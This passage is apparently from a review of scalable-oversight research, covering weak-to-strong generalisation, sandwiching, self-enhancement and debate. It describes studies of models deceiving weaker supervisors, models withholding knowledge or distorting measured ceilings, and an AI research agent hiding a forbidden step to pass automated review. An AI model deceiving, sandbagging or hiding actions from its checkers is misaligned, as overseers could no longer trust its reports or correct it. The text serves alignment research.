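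Whether a student outperforms its teacher depends on the kind of student. A model that only counts words could reproduce the rule exactly and would learn nothing more. The researchers instead trained a linear classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that gives texts with similar meanings similar representations.

They summarise the neighbourhood structure with a number c. If c is 0.85, any sizeable set of correctly labelled reviews has neighbours among a share of the mislabelled ones that is at least 0.85 times as large. A set containing 40% of the correctly labelled reviews, for instance, would have neighbours among at least 34% of the mislabelled ones. For a student that always gives neighbours the same label, they proved under some further conditions that:

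student's error ≤ D + α(1 − 1.5c)

Here α is the teacher's error rate and D is how often the student disagrees with the teacher. Without any neighbourhood structure, c is zero, and the formula only limits the student's error to α + D. A higher c lowers this limit.

The table shows results for the reviews that the rule labelled. The students' figures are the worst of five training runs, and the limits come from a tighter version of the formula.

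| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's error, α | 11% | 33% |
| Neighbourhood measure, c | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Student's disagreement with teacher, D | 12% | 29% |
| Calculated limit on student's error | 5% | 37% |
| Student's actual error | 4% | 35% |

The student corrected most of the teacher's mistakes on negative reviews. On positive reviews, where c was much lower and the calculation had indicated that correction might fail, it did slightly worse than the teacher. The student also learned to classify reviews that contained neither word, with error rates of 16% for negative reviews and 29% for positive ones. This was a small test on one dataset, and the researchers could only estimate c because calculating it exactly would mean checking too many sets of reviews.

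Disagreement with the teacher raises the limit on the student's error in Lang and colleagues' formula, because a student can disagree with correct labels as well as wrong ones. It lowers the limit in Charikar and colleagues' inequality because their assumptions guarantee that the disagreement left after training is an improvement overall. Lang and colleagues don't make those assumptions.

### What pretraining contributes

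Both explanations assume that the student already represents the task well. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when it does not. In the paper's mathematical model, the correct answer depends on one direction in data with many dimensions, and the student has to find that direction. Similarly, a credit score might depend on one particular weighted sum of thousands of facts about a person.

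A student without pretraining starts in a random direction, which is almost certainly nearly perpendicular to the true one. With 10,000 dimensions, the angle between them is typically within about a degree of 90. Yao and colleagues adapt an earlier result to show that such a student makes no real progress even with true labels, and ends up worse than a weak teacher that has found roughly the right direction.

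They treat pretraining as moving the student's starting point close to the truth. They proved that near the truth, the correct part of the teacher's labels pulls the student closer more strongly than the teacher's bias pushes it away. The student gets closer until the two balance, which happens earlier with a more biased teacher. The proof covers starting points within 0.6 to 6.1 degrees of the truth, depending on the function to be learned. In simulations, students succeeded from as far as about 50 degrees away.

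The failure without pretraining is partly built into this model, because the researchers chose functions that are too hard to learn from scratch. They acknowledge that other theoretical work has found weak-to-strong generalisation without pretraining in some settings. Their tests on real language models provide more direct evidence. The students were hundreds of copies of the Pythia and OLMo models, saved at different stages of pretraining. Early copies failed to outperform their teachers, and the ability emerged later in what the researchers describe as a phase transition. It also correlated with how clearly a model represented concepts as directions in its internal activity, but this doesn't show that the representations caused the improvement.

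Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, examined how a weak teacher could draw out one particular ability in a student. They studied small two-layer neural networks that learn a reward with one part for each of several tasks. For each task, pretraining has given the student a small set of directions that contains the right one. The teacher is a smaller network that specialises in one of the tasks.

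They proved that the student can find the right direction for that task with a number of examples that grows roughly as s^1.5, where s is the number of dimensions pretraining has narrowed the search to. If s is 100, s^1.5 is 1,000, even if the full data has a million dimensions. Under further conditions, the student also keeps what it knew about the other tasks, whereas ordinary fine-tuning on correct rewards would make it forget those that resemble the target.

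This comparison does not show that weak labels are better than correct ones, because in the weak-to-strong version the student also trains on examples concentrated on the target task, and the method transforms the teacher's scores before using them. The theory guarantees only that the student gets about as close to the right direction as its teacher. It explains how weak labels could draw out an ability, but not why the student would then surpass the teacher. Awano and Suzuki tested the theory only on synthetic data.

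### Mistakes that are easy to copy

If students improve because they can't easily copy their teachers' mistakes, they should improve less when the mistakes are easy to copy. Burns and colleagues tested this with a set of science questions and linear probes on a language model's internal activity. Each teacher was a probe that could use only some of the features available to its student, so the student could reproduce the teacher's answers exactly. The students barely outperformed their teachers. When the researchers replaced the teachers' mistakes with the same number of random ones, the students became much more accurate than the labels they learned from.

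The researchers also took correct labels for several language tasks and made a fixed share of them wrong in different ways. In one version, they changed the labels of the longest questions. Students learned these mistakes much faster than a weak model's mistakes, because question length is an easy pattern to learn. With random mistakes, accuracy often kept improving throughout training. PGR varied greatly between the versions even though all of them had the same number of wrong labels, so a teacher's accuracy alone is a poor guide to how well its student will do.

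Human supervisors are likely to make systematic mistakes, such as being right on easy cases and wrong on hard ones. Burns and colleagues trained models on the correct moves for easy chess puzzles only, to separate the effect of difficulty from that of wrong labels. The models improved on average across all puzzles, but on the hardest ones they did no better than without fine-tuning, and sometimes slightly worse. Large models trained only on easy language questions often did well on questions of all difficulties, so the problem does not affect every task.

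### Biased and unfamiliar data

A teacher can also learn a misleading shortcut. In photographs, cows usually stand in pastures and camels in deserts, so a classifier may learn to recognise the background instead of the animal. It then makes mistakes mostly on a minority of pictures, such as those of cows on sand. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied how a student's improvement depends on the size of this minority in the teacher's training data and in the student's.

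In a simplified mathematical model, a student with enough data provably outperforms its teacher whenever the minority's share is the same in both sets. When the shares differ, the gain tends to fall in proportion to the square of the difference, and it can disappear however much data the student has. A difference of 30 percentage points would then reduce the gain by about nine times as much as a difference of 10.

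They found a similar pattern with five pretrained image models and four image datasets. In the Waterbirds dataset, the background usually matches the type of bird, and only 5% of the original training pictures are exceptions, or "minority" pictures. Adding minority pictures to the student's data helped if the teacher had learned from balanced data. If the teacher had learned from the original data, the student improved most when its own data had the same imbalance, and less as that data became more balanced. A likely reason is that a biased teacher mislabels many minority pictures, so adding more of them also adds more wrong labels. Collecting balanced data, a common remedy for bias, can therefore reduce the student's improvement when a biased teacher provides the labels.

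Liu and colleagues reduced the problem by training the student a second time on the examples where it was most confident, using a loss that penalises disagreement with the teacher less. This improved accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. The average relative improvement ranged from 4.3% to 11.7% across the four datasets, and accuracy for the worst-off group on Waterbirds rose by 21.1%. When the teacher was the biased one, the method worked partly by leaving out minority pictures, which made the student's data more like the teacher's. Burns and colleagues had tried the same kind of loss on language tasks without success.

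Teachers also make more mistakes on unfamiliar data. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, give the example of a radiologist who misreads scans from a different kind of machine. To reproduce this, they trained a teacher on ordinary photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and had it label corrupted versions for the student. The student was less accurate than its teacher for 11 of the 19 types of corruption.

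The proposed remedy, RAVEN, uses several teachers and learns how much weight to give each one. Teachers that perform about equally well on familiar data can differ widely on unfamiliar data, so choosing the right one matters more there. The student first trains only on examples where all the teachers agree. It then alternates between fitting the teachers' weighted labels and adjusting the weights to favour the teachers whose labels match its own predictions. The best teacher usually ended up with the highest weight, even though RAVEN never used true labels.

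Jeon and colleagues report improvements of 33% to 57% over the best competing method on unfamiliar data, depending on the type of task. In one test, which was close to alignment practice, the teachers had learned to judge helpfulness but had to label responses for harmlessness. However, the method works only if it can find at least one teacher that performs well on the new data. If all the teachers mislabelled the new scans in the same way, no set of weights would correct the error.

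### Mistakes the teacher cannot notice

A student that outperforms its teacher on average may still do worst where the teacher is least able to notice. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Super(ficial)-alignment*, tested this by giving students two conflicting goals. A weak model first learned from 4,000 correctly labelled pairs of responses to pick the less harmful one in each pair. It then labelled another 4,000 pairs to train a stronger model. The students and teachers included GPT-2 models of several sizes, two larger OPT models and, in later experiments, Mistral-7B.

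The researchers trained each student once on the harmlessness labels alone and once with a competing goal. In one version, the student received an extra reward for favouring the harmful response whenever it already leaned that way. In a more realistic version, it also trained on 4,000 examples of helpful responses. The competing goal made the student get some harmlessness questions wrong that it would otherwise have got right. Yang and colleagues measured how many of these lost answers the teacher would have been unable to catch:

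deception score = lost answers that the strong model knows and the weak one doesn't / all lost answers

A model "knows" an answer if, after training on true labels, it gives the correct choice a probability of at least 75%. If the competing goal makes the student lose 100 correct answers, and only the strong model knows 40 of them, the score is 0.4.

When the models learned to rate responses, every deception score was around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5, especially with the weakest teacher. Deception scores rose as the student became stronger or the teacher weaker. The pattern was similar for models trained directly on the weak model's preferences, without information about its confidence.

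A positive score alone does not show that students target gaps in their teachers' knowledge. A stronger student has a larger area of knowledge that its teacher lacks, so more of the lost answers would fall in that area by chance. Yang and colleagues checked this with GPT-2-XL as the teacher and found that the score grew faster than the area. They conclude that stronger models are probably more prone to deceive weaker ones.

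A simpler explanation is that the student gets its poorest training signal on questions the teacher doesn't know. In the scoring experiments, the student learned to match the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher gave the correct response a probability of only 55%, the student would learn an equally slight preference, which a competing goal could easily reverse. The student would then stop giving correct answers to these questions without representing what the teacher knows, let alone trying to deceive it.

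This explanation would also fit the failure of one proposed remedy. The researchers trained students only on correct labels that the teacher was confident about, but this didn't lower the scores. Such labels still give no guidance on questions the teacher doesn't know. Passing the supervision through a model of intermediate size did lower the scores, though most of the problem remained.

The practical risk doesn't depend on which explanation is right. Developers usually train models for several goals at once, and supervisors who check only the answers they understand would miss many of the harmful ones.

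### Imitating people and learning from their answers

Burns and colleagues acknowledge two differences between their experiments and human supervision of superhuman models. Both could make the results look better than they should.

Future models may imitate their supervisors more easily than the students in the GPT-4 experiments could. Pretraining on human writing gives a language model a lot of practice at predicting what people would say, including their mistakes, whereas those students had no comparable practice at predicting the mistakes of small models. A superhuman model trained on human labels might therefore learn to give the answer a person would give, even when it could give a better one.

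To test an extreme version of this, the researchers added a sentence to every question stating whether the teacher thought the proposed answer was correct, then asked for the student's opinion. The student could copy the teacher's labels just by reading the added sentence. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with plain fine-tuning, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss, although the confidence loss still produced some improvement on several tasks.

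The result shows that the student's difficulty in copying mistakes is essential to the gain. Nearly all of the gain disappeared when that difficulty was removed, even though the student's knowledge was unchanged. We can't tell from this how much improvement would remain in practice, because a real supervisor's answer wouldn't usually appear in the question and a superhuman model would have to predict it. Burns and colleagues suggest a more realistic check, in which children of about eight or nine would supervise the strongest available models.

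The other difference is that the pretraining data contained human-level answers. The GPT-4 models' data probably included many science questions like those in the tests, with answers. For chess, it included games by players rated at least 1800, so the models had been trained on many strong moves before any weak model supervised them. Nobody can write comparable examples of superhuman work for a model to train on. A superhuman model might develop its abilities in other ways, for instance through reinforcement learning, and weak labels might be less effective at eliciting them.

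The researchers tested whether a student could improve without having seen such answers. The teacher was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The students were built on two DINO models, which had learned from images without labels. The researchers trained a linear classifier on top of each DINO model, using AlexNet's labels for 40,000 ImageNet pictures.

| | Accuracy (%) | Strong ceiling (%) | PGR |
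|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (teacher) | 56.6 | – | – |
| Student with smaller gap to teacher | 60.7 | 63.7 | 0.58 |
| Student with larger gap to teacher | 64.2 | 74.9 | 0.42 |

Both students clearly outperformed AlexNet, so a student doesn't need to have seen the answers during pretraining. This fits Yao and colleagues' theory that pretraining on unlabelled data is enough if it brings the student close to the right concept. But the test involved recognising objects in photographs, which people do well, and learning from images may make the differences between such objects unusually prominent. In image experiments that also used AlexNet and a DINO model, Jeon and colleagues found that the student's advantage often disappeared when the pictures were unfamiliar to the teacher.

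## The three paradigms compared on assumptions and measured gains

Sandwiching, self-enhancement and weak-to-strong generalisation place different demands on the supervisor and on the supervised model.

| | Sandwiching | Self-enhancement | Weak-to-strong generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the signal | A non-expert with a model's help | The model's own judgements, agreement among its answers, or models of similar ability | Labels from a less capable model |
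| What the supervisor must be able to do | Understand the task and recognise a better answer once helped | Judge answers better than it produces them, or be more consistent when right than when wrong | Be right fairly often, and make mistakes that the student can't easily predict |
| What the supervised model must already know | Facts or skills that the non-expert lacks | Enough to produce a good answer some of the time | A concept close to the intended one, usually from pretraining |
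| Where ground truth enters | Scoring the result | Scoring the result, and sometimes training the judge or deciding when to stop | Training the weak supervisor, measuring the strong ceiling and scoring the student |
| Typical failure | The person accepts a plausible falsehood | The model's scores for its own work rise while the work gets worse | The student copies systematic mistakes |

Many of the experiments used more ground truth than a real supervisor would have, such as correct answers shown to participants, experts' ratings of proofs or true labels for the weak supervisor. For a task that nobody can judge, this ground truth would have to come from easier tasks.

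A sandwiching experiment usually produces answers that a person and a model reached together, while self-enhancement and weak-to-strong generalisation produce a retrained model. Developers could train a model on the assisted answers, but its own answers might be better or worse than the ones it learned from.

### One task measured from different baselines

Suppose a non-expert and a weak model each answer 60% of the questions in a task correctly. A stronger model gets 70% right when simply prompted and 90% after training on ground truth. A non-expert using the stronger model reaches 78%, self-enhancement brings the stronger model to 76%, and training it on the weak model's labels brings it to 75%.

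Each result can be expressed as a share of the gap between a baseline and the 90% ceiling, as in performance gap recovered (PGR). But researchers usually use the weak supervisor's performance as the baseline for weak-to-strong training, and what the strong model can already do as the baseline for sandwiching and self-enhancement.

| | Accuracy (%) | Share from usual baseline | Share from 70% | Share from 60% |
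|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted humans | 78 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Self-enhancement | 76 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| Weak-to-strong training | 75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The method with the lowest accuracy looks best when each method is measured from its usual baseline, but it comes last when all are measured from the same baseline, whichever of the two is used. Prompting the strong model without the weak labels would already give a share of 0.33 when measured from 60%, so two-thirds of the weak-to-strong result was available without any training.

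Measuring from the weak supervisor's performance suited Burns and colleagues, who wanted to know whether the student merely imitates its supervisor. But 70% is the better baseline for comparing the three methods, because a developer choosing between them needs to know how much each adds to the model they already have.

The choice of baseline matters just as much for real results. On MMLU, Bowman and colleagues' participants averaged 57.2% alone and 75.4% with the model, the best version of the model scored 65.6%, and the estimate for experts was 90.0%:

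- from the unassisted person: (75.4 − 57.2) / (90.0 − 57.2) ≈ 0.55
- from the best model: (75.4 − 65.6) / (90.0 − 65.6) ≈ 0.40

The same calculation for QuALITY gives 0.63 and 0.37. Assistance therefore looks more effective on QuALITY when measured from the person's score and slightly less effective when measured from the model's score, because people did so poorly without help.

The ceiling for MMLU is an estimate, so it is much less certain than the ceiling in a weak-to-strong experiment. If the true figure were 85%, the shares would be 0.65 and 0.51. The MMLU ceiling also measures expert performance, whereas a strong ceiling measures what the model itself can do after training on true labels. Bowman and colleagues did not train their model this way. If such training had brought it to only 75%, the assisted participants would have recovered slightly more than the whole gap, which is possible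 because people also contribute their own knowledge. The study's 0.40 is therefore not equivalent to a PGR of 0.40 from a weak-to-strong experiment.

### Kim and colleagues' two premises

Kim, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Research Superalignment Should Advance Now with Alternating Competence and Conformity Optimization*, argue that all three paradigms fall short for reasons that better engineering alone won't fix. They separate a model's capacity, which is the information, knowledge and skills it has absorbed, from its capability, which is how well it actually performs. Capability in this sense includes behaving in line with human values as well as doing tasks competently. They define superalignment, the alignment of AI that far exceeds people, as reducing this gap without changing the model's capacity:

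gap = |D_U − D_C|

D_U is the model's lead over people in capability and D_C is its lead in capacity. A model that knows far more medicine than any doctor but gives only average advice has a large gap. The formula needs comparable measures of the two leads, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that how to evaluate superalignment completely is still an open problem.

They think that superalignment is possible if two premises hold:

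1. Larger models and more training data can produce superhuman capacity.
2. Once capacity and capability are high enough, training can close a moderate gap between them without ground truth.

In their account, sandwiching fails the first premise because talking to a model doesn't add to what it knows, and the second because people can't reliably judge superhuman work, even when it is broken into parts. Self-enhancement fails the first because a model that learns from its own output gains no new knowledge and may lose some through collapse. It fails the second because self-preference and accumulated errors distort the signal. Weak-to-strong generalisation fails the first when the task isn't salient to the student, meaning the student doesn't readily apply what it knows, and the second when the student imitates a much weaker teacher.

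The objections based on the first premise are weak. The premise is about what larger models and more data can do, so it can still be true if a supervision method leaves a model's knowledge unchanged. Kim and colleagues' own definition requires capacity to stay the same. They later argue that the premise is probably true, since scaling continues to work and a model that has mastered all human data already knows far more than any person. If so, pretraining can supply the knowledge, and the three paradigms only have to draw it out.

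Their objections based on the second premise are more serious, because each paradigm produces a flawed signal. But the premise covers only moderate gaps. Evidence that a method fails across a large gap, or that current versions have flaws, does not rule out that the method could close a smaller one. The strength of the argument therefore depends on how general and severe the failures are, which Kim and colleagues tested in three sets of experiments.

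### Debates between unequal models

The debates used two OpenAI models, GPT-4-Turbo and the more capable GPT-4o. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one for three rounds, and then a model judged the debate. The questions came from GPQA, a graduate-level science test, and QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test whose stories the judge couldn't see. The table shows how often the judge chose the right answer.

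| Debater for right answer | Debater for wrong answer | GPQA, GPT-4-Turbo judging (%) | GPQA, GPT-4o judging (%) | QuALITY, GPT-4-Turbo judging (%) | QuALITY, GPT-4o judging (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 52.7 | 65.0 | 48.1 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4-Turbo | 52.8 | 57.0 | 71.5 | 68.4 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4o | 52.0 | 51.9 | 68.6 | 62.8 |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4-Turbo | 55.4 | 65.8 | 79.5 | 83.0 |
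| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 55.1 | 59.9 | 77.9 | 78.2 |

Judges did worst when the stronger model defended the wrong answer. With GPT-4o as the judge, assigning the stronger debater the wrong answer instead of the right one lowered accuracy by 20 points on QuALITY and 14 on GPQA. One debate about a short story was over whether a ship had made a round trip. GPT-4o cited specific passages, while GPT-4-Turbo kept returning to the single word "back".

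Kim and colleagues also conclude that a stronger judge matters more than a stronger debater, but their figures suggest the opposite. Averaged over all debates, replacing GPT-4-Turbo with GPT-4o as the judge raised accuracy by less than two points. The same replacement for the debater defending the right answer raised it by almost nine points. When the stronger model defended the wrong answer, the stronger judge did slightly worse than the weaker one.

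The difference between the results on the two tests fits the earlier experiments with readers. On QuALITY, judges who hadn't seen the story were more accurate with any debate than without one, even when the stronger model defended the wrong answer. On GPQA, where judges had the whole question and lacked only skill, GPT-4o did worse after three of the four kinds of debate than it did alone. This supports Kim and colleagues' concern about judges who can't evaluate the arguments. But differences of a few points are unreliable, since some of the results come from only 47 questions.

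No people took part in the experiment, although Kim and colleagues present the results as evidence that AI debaters might mislead humans. They also tested only debate, one of several protocols. The two sides in a debate may not always be equally capable, and the experiment shows that debate can fail when the more capable debater is on the wrong side. But it can't show that sandwiching fails in general.

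### Self-training and flipped labels

Kim and colleagues tested self-enhancement on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They first trained each model on true labels to judge whether an answer was correct and explain why. The model then wrote four such judgements for each new question. The researchers ranked these by the average probability the model had assigned to its own words, and trained the model to prefer the more probable ones.

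This helped the smallest model by 2.2 points on GPQA and 0.9 on QuALITY. The largest model lost 2.7 points on GPQA and about 8 on QuALITY (from 61.6% to 53.7%). This kind of training may therefore be riskier for larger models, although three sizes from one family are little evidence for a trend.

The ranking also represents self-enhancement poorly. A model can assign a sentence high probability simply because it is conventional, and He and colleagues found that rewarding average confidence eventually leads to repetition. The models in this test never criticised their answers, compared them or checked them for consistency. Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding model and Shao and colleagues' proof writer used more informative signals and improved. The test shows that having a judge as able as the model doesn't make self-training safe, which the theory of the generation-verification gap also implies.

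To study weak supervision, Kim and colleagues reversed a random share of the true-or-false labels in CosmosQA, a set of reading questions that require common sense, and then trained models on it. The table shows the accuracy of four of the six models on test questions with correct labels.

| Labels reversed (%) | GPT-2 | Phi-3.5 Mini | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.0 | 83.8 | 86.6 | 87.2 |
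| 20 | 67.2 | 81.8 | 80.9 | 81.1 |
| 30 | 58.8 | 77.8 | 59.4 | 76.3 |
| 40 | 57.7 | 76.8 | 56.1 | 56.4 |
| 100 | 35.0 | 16.2 | 13.3 | 12.1 |

They interpret this as evidence that more capable models are more susceptible to errors in their labels. The larger models lost more accuracy as errors increased, but they also started with higher accuracy. With 30% of the labels reversed, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was far more accurate than GPT-2 and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. It was also more accurate than its labels, 70% of which were correct. Phi-3.5 Mini reached 76.8% accuracy when only 60% of its labels were correct. Although the experiment was meant to show the dangers of flawed supervision, both of these students improved on the supervision they received.

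The model in the bottom row scores 12% because it was trained on entirely reversed labels and learned the task very well, but backwards. A weak supervisor's mistakes aren't random either, but it is right more often than wrong, which creates a different problem. Burns and colleagues found that students resist random mistakes better than systematic ones, so tests with random errors can't show how much students would copy real supervisors' mistakes.

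A further experiment by Kim and colleagues counts against their general conclusion. A Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters labelled pairs of responses to train one with 1.5 billion. They tested the models on RewardBench, which measures how well a model picks the better of two responses in each of four categories. The student's four scores added up to 256 out of 400, compared with 247 for its teacher and 228 for a copy of the larger model trained on the original preferences.

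PGR makes no sense here because the supposed ceiling is below the supervisor. The student beat both, yet the formula would give it a score of about −0.5. Weak supervision may not have caused the success, since the student did equally well (256) with labels from a model of its own size. The larger model also started out worse than the smaller one (174 points against 212), so calling it the strong model is questionable.

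The largest model in the training experiments had 7 billion parameters, a limitation that Kim and colleagues acknowledge. Their tests support specific warnings about unequal debaters, confidence-based self-training and heavily corrupted labels. The claim that existing paradigms can't provide an adequate signal for superhuman tasks may still be right, but it rests mainly on the argument about human judgement, not on these measurements. Because they believe superalignment is achievable, they treat the claim as a reason to find better signals.

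### Where the categories overlap

Kim and colleagues classify debate as sandwiching if a person judges it, and as self-enhancement if several models debate until they agree. By that rule, their own debate experiments belong mostly under self-enhancement, because a model of similar ability judged the debates. They present the experiments under sandwiching because that model stands in for a person.

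Debate in which a weak model judges stronger debaters is even harder to classify. Kenton and colleagues used weak judges to imitate people with limited knowledge, which makes the experiment artificial sandwiching. If developers trained the debaters on the judge's verdicts, the training signal would come from a less capable model, as in weak-to-strong generalisation. If the debaters were copies of one model, each exposing the other's mistakes, the useful information would come from the supervised model, as in self-enhancement.

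A study's label matters less than who makes the final judgement, whose information that judgement relies on, and whether a model is trained on it. For example, a weak judge might approve 60% of correct solutions alone and 75% after reading a stronger model's critique. Researchers who call this sandwiching would compare the assisted judge with the stronger model's unaided verdict. Those who call it weak-to-strong generalisation would train a student on the judge's verdicts and compare the student with the judge. Both groups could report success while measuring different things.

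Constitutional AI and Shao and colleagues' proof verifier cross the boundary in another way, because both depend on human input. They are better described as extensions of human supervision than as supervision by a model alone, and their results provide little evidence about what would happen without that input.

### When a model withholds or distorts what it knows

In the invented task, the model answered 70% of the questions correctly but could have answered 90%. It may have imitated careless writing from its training data or misunderstood what the user wanted. A more capable model might also hold back deliberately. The accuracy figures would be the same in each case, but the shortfall would be easier to detect in some cases than in others.

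People questioning a model can detect a distortion that leaves a trace, such as a contradiction or a false quotation, but they are much less likely to detect one that the model maintains consistently. Bowman and colleagues suggest that uncovering knowledge the model won't express when asked might require different incentives, or tools for examining its internal activity.

Some protocols deliberately include distortion in the test. Besides debate, Bowman and colleagues mention market-making, where a single debater tries to change the judge's belief as much as possible at each turn. But researchers who assign a model the wrong answer know it will mislead, and in debate they also give it an opponent who benefits from exposing it. If two copies of a model both avoided some fact, the judge would remain unaware of it.

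Hilton, Marie_DB and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, add three requirements that must be met before debate could solve outer alignment, the problem of making the training signal reward the intended behaviour. People must provide good input. Training must explore enough of the model's possible behaviour, since it can't reward an honest argument that the model never tries. Researchers must also solve the problem of obfuscated arguments, long arguments containing an error that nobody can locate. If one step in 100 is false and the honest debater can only guess which, they have a 1% chance of finding it with a single challenge.

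Self-enhancement offers the least protection against a model that hides what it knows. The model can hide a fact when judging answers as well as when giving them, and majority-vote training would remove the occasional correct answers that could have revealed its knowledge. A separate judge helps only if it knows the fact and doesn't have the same reason to hide it.

Weak-to-strong training changes the model directly and doesn't depend on the model offering information, so it could bring out knowledge that questioning would miss. But the results are hard to interpret. Suppose the invented task consists of 100 two-option questions and the student disagrees with its supervisor on 25. It corrects 20 of the supervisor's mistakes and gets the other five questions wrong, which raises accuracy from 60% to 75%. The supervisor sees 25 disagreements and can't tell the corrections from the errors, whether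 or not the errors are deliberate.

Withholding would also distort the measurement. Suppose the model held back even during training on ground truth, so that researchers measured a ceiling of 80% instead of 90%. The weak-to-strong student's PGR would rise from 0.50 to 0.75, and the assisted humans' share from 0.40 to 0.80, although neither had become more accurate. So the model may be hiding part of what it can do even when the share of the gap recovered is high.

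### Whether results on today's models carry over

Cotra's 2021 essay proposed practising on models that exceed typical people at particular tasks, partly in the hope of finding methods for much more capable models sooner. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Evan Hubinger, then both researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, commented on a draft. They supported parts of the proposal but doubted that training a model from the outside would address the central problem.

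Yudkowsky pointed out that GPT-3 contained much medical knowledge, but nobody knew where it was or how to make the model apply it. He was more hopeful about finding that knowledge inside the model than about applying more pressure to a black box. Hubinger agreed, and considered research into how language models work internally the most valuable direction within ordinary machine learning. He worried that researchers who concentrated on particular tasks would learn less about the core problem, but came to accept that telling them to make models answer honestly might not focus them on it either. Cotra was also interested in understanding models, but doubted that tools resembling neuroscience would work for concepts that people don't have. She revised the draft to put less emphasis on human feedback.

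Yudkowsky was more positive about sandwiching itself. He thought it could lead to the important question of how to use a system that searches for convincing answers without letting it fool the people in charge. Researchers could develop a method with people who are easy to fool, then have people who are harder to fool check the results. His conditions were that researchers not try too many times, that the system not be too capable, and that it not anticipate the second group.

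Those conditions limit what a successful experiment can show about a superhuman model, which by definition can fool the experts too. Some current models may already fail the third condition, since one of Anthropic's research agents hid a forbidden step so that its method would pass an automated review. Repeated attempts are also common, as in the automated search for weak-to-strong methods.

Researchers disagree more fundamentally about how a model will generalise, since many different behaviours can fit the same training data. A model might learn to give correct answers, or to give whatever answers its checkers will accept. These behaviours differ only on questions the checkers cannot judge correctly, so scores on other questions cannot distinguish them. Cotra called the assumption that a model will learn the behaviour that is worst for people "pessimal", meaning the worst case. Yudkowsky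 replied that the word aptly described everyone's experience with machine learning so far. Cotra answered that many alignment researchers see more human-like generalisation in neural networks and find it encouraging, though she was uncertain herself.

Checkable tasks don't remove this problem either. Yudkowsky noted that even a perfect training signal, such as the result of a game, leaves the problem of inner alignment: the model may learn the goal that the signal rewards, or some other goal that happened to produce good scores. Cotra changed her description of AlphaGo Zero to acknowledge that this might matter at a large enough scale.

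Five years later, at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026, Yudkowsky debated scalable oversight with Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of Resolution, which 80,000 Hours describes as a new organisation researching superintelligence alignment. They began the 90-minute debate by taking turns to state beliefs that the other might reject, and raised their hands higher the more they disagreed. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), Yudkowsky first proposed that superalignment is beyond the reach of current human institutions or anything close to them, and Irving signalled strong disagreement.

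Although Irving disagrees, he has written that studies of scalable oversight since the original work on obfuscated arguments have been too underpowered to detect the problem, and he wants more trials with people and datasets designed to expose it. He also finds the main AI companies' alignment plans plausible but sees little evidence that they will scale to superintelligence. QuALITY's questions are about short stories and need only short arguments, so success on them is almost no evidence that a method can catch errors hidden in an argument with hundreds of steps. But researchers can build tasks that have such long arguments and known answers, so this weakness is easier to test for than a model's hidden goals.

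Results from several generations of models would be more informative than a single success. Kim and colleagues suggest testing increasingly capable models on increasingly hard tasks to see whether alignment failures become more common or reverse direction as the models grow. This method works if change is gradual. Yudkowsky expected tools for examining models to provide some warnings at first, until a model could conceal its thoughts from them. If measured honesty improved steadily, researchers could not tell from that whether the model had become more honest or better at concealment.

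Paul Christiano, who led alignment work at OpenAI and now heads the Alignment Research Center, expects current methods to remain useful for a limited time, with better graders and fixes for reward hacking helping for the next few generations of models (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He gives no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and hopes that AI systems will find a solution as they improve.

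## Combining the paradigms

The three paradigms have different weaknesses, which is the main argument for using them together. A developer could ask assisted reviewers to label the questions they can handle, train a strong model on those labels, and rely on it to generalise to the rest. Assistance would leave fewer mistakes in the labels for the strong model to copy, and generalisation would cover the questions where assistance fails.

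### Leike's combinations

Jan Leike, who worked with Burns on the GPT-4 experiments, lists eight ways to combine the paradigms in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* (2023). He uses "scalable oversight" in the narrower sense of methods that help the supervisor judge.

In the most direct combination, people compare pairs of answers with a model's help. The strongest available model then learns from these comparisons, using the best weak-to-strong technique, to act as a reward model. In a debate version, people judge a limited number of debates, and the strong model learns to judge new ones. In a decomposition version, the reward model scores the small tasks that cannot be split further. Developers could also apply the two methods one after the other, in either order, to the model that does the work.

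Developers could also divide the tasks, using assisted judgement where it works and relying on generalisation where labels are scarce, conditions change after deployment, or checking an answer is no easier than producing it. They can also use one method to check the other. For example, they might train a model with assisted feedback, then score it with a reward model that learned from human labels through weak-to-strong training. Or they might train the model with that reward model, then have people use the finished model as an assistant to look for problems in its own behaviour.

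Leike favours such checks because the alternative, weak-to-strong training on tasks that nobody can evaluate, requires what he calls a "leap of faith on generalization". A superhuman model would probably know when people were taking that leap, and he considers this a natural moment for it to turn on them. He would rather have many ways to catch a lie, by checking whether a model's claims agree with its answers to reworded questions, with its own critiques, and with the claims of copies trained on human labels. Each added check makes it harder to lie consistently, and he hopes to make it too hard for even the best models. But a model that is consistently wrong without lying can also pass all these checks, as the experiments with coherent labels showed.

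Leike also guessed how much each method would have to contribute. His target is a model with up to 10,000 times the effective pretraining compute of a human-level one. Simple weak-to-strong training might cover a factor of 10, and another 10 to 100 might come from judging being easier than doing. That leaves a factor of 10 to 100 for assisted oversight and other techniques. The figure for judging has some empirical basis in OpenAI's earlier work on InstructGPT, where the compute gap between what workers could write and what they could evaluate was a factor of roughly 100 to 1,000. The estimate is rough, partly because models have uneven skills. A model that matches researchers at every relevant task will be far ahead of them at many, and may lie outside the target range.

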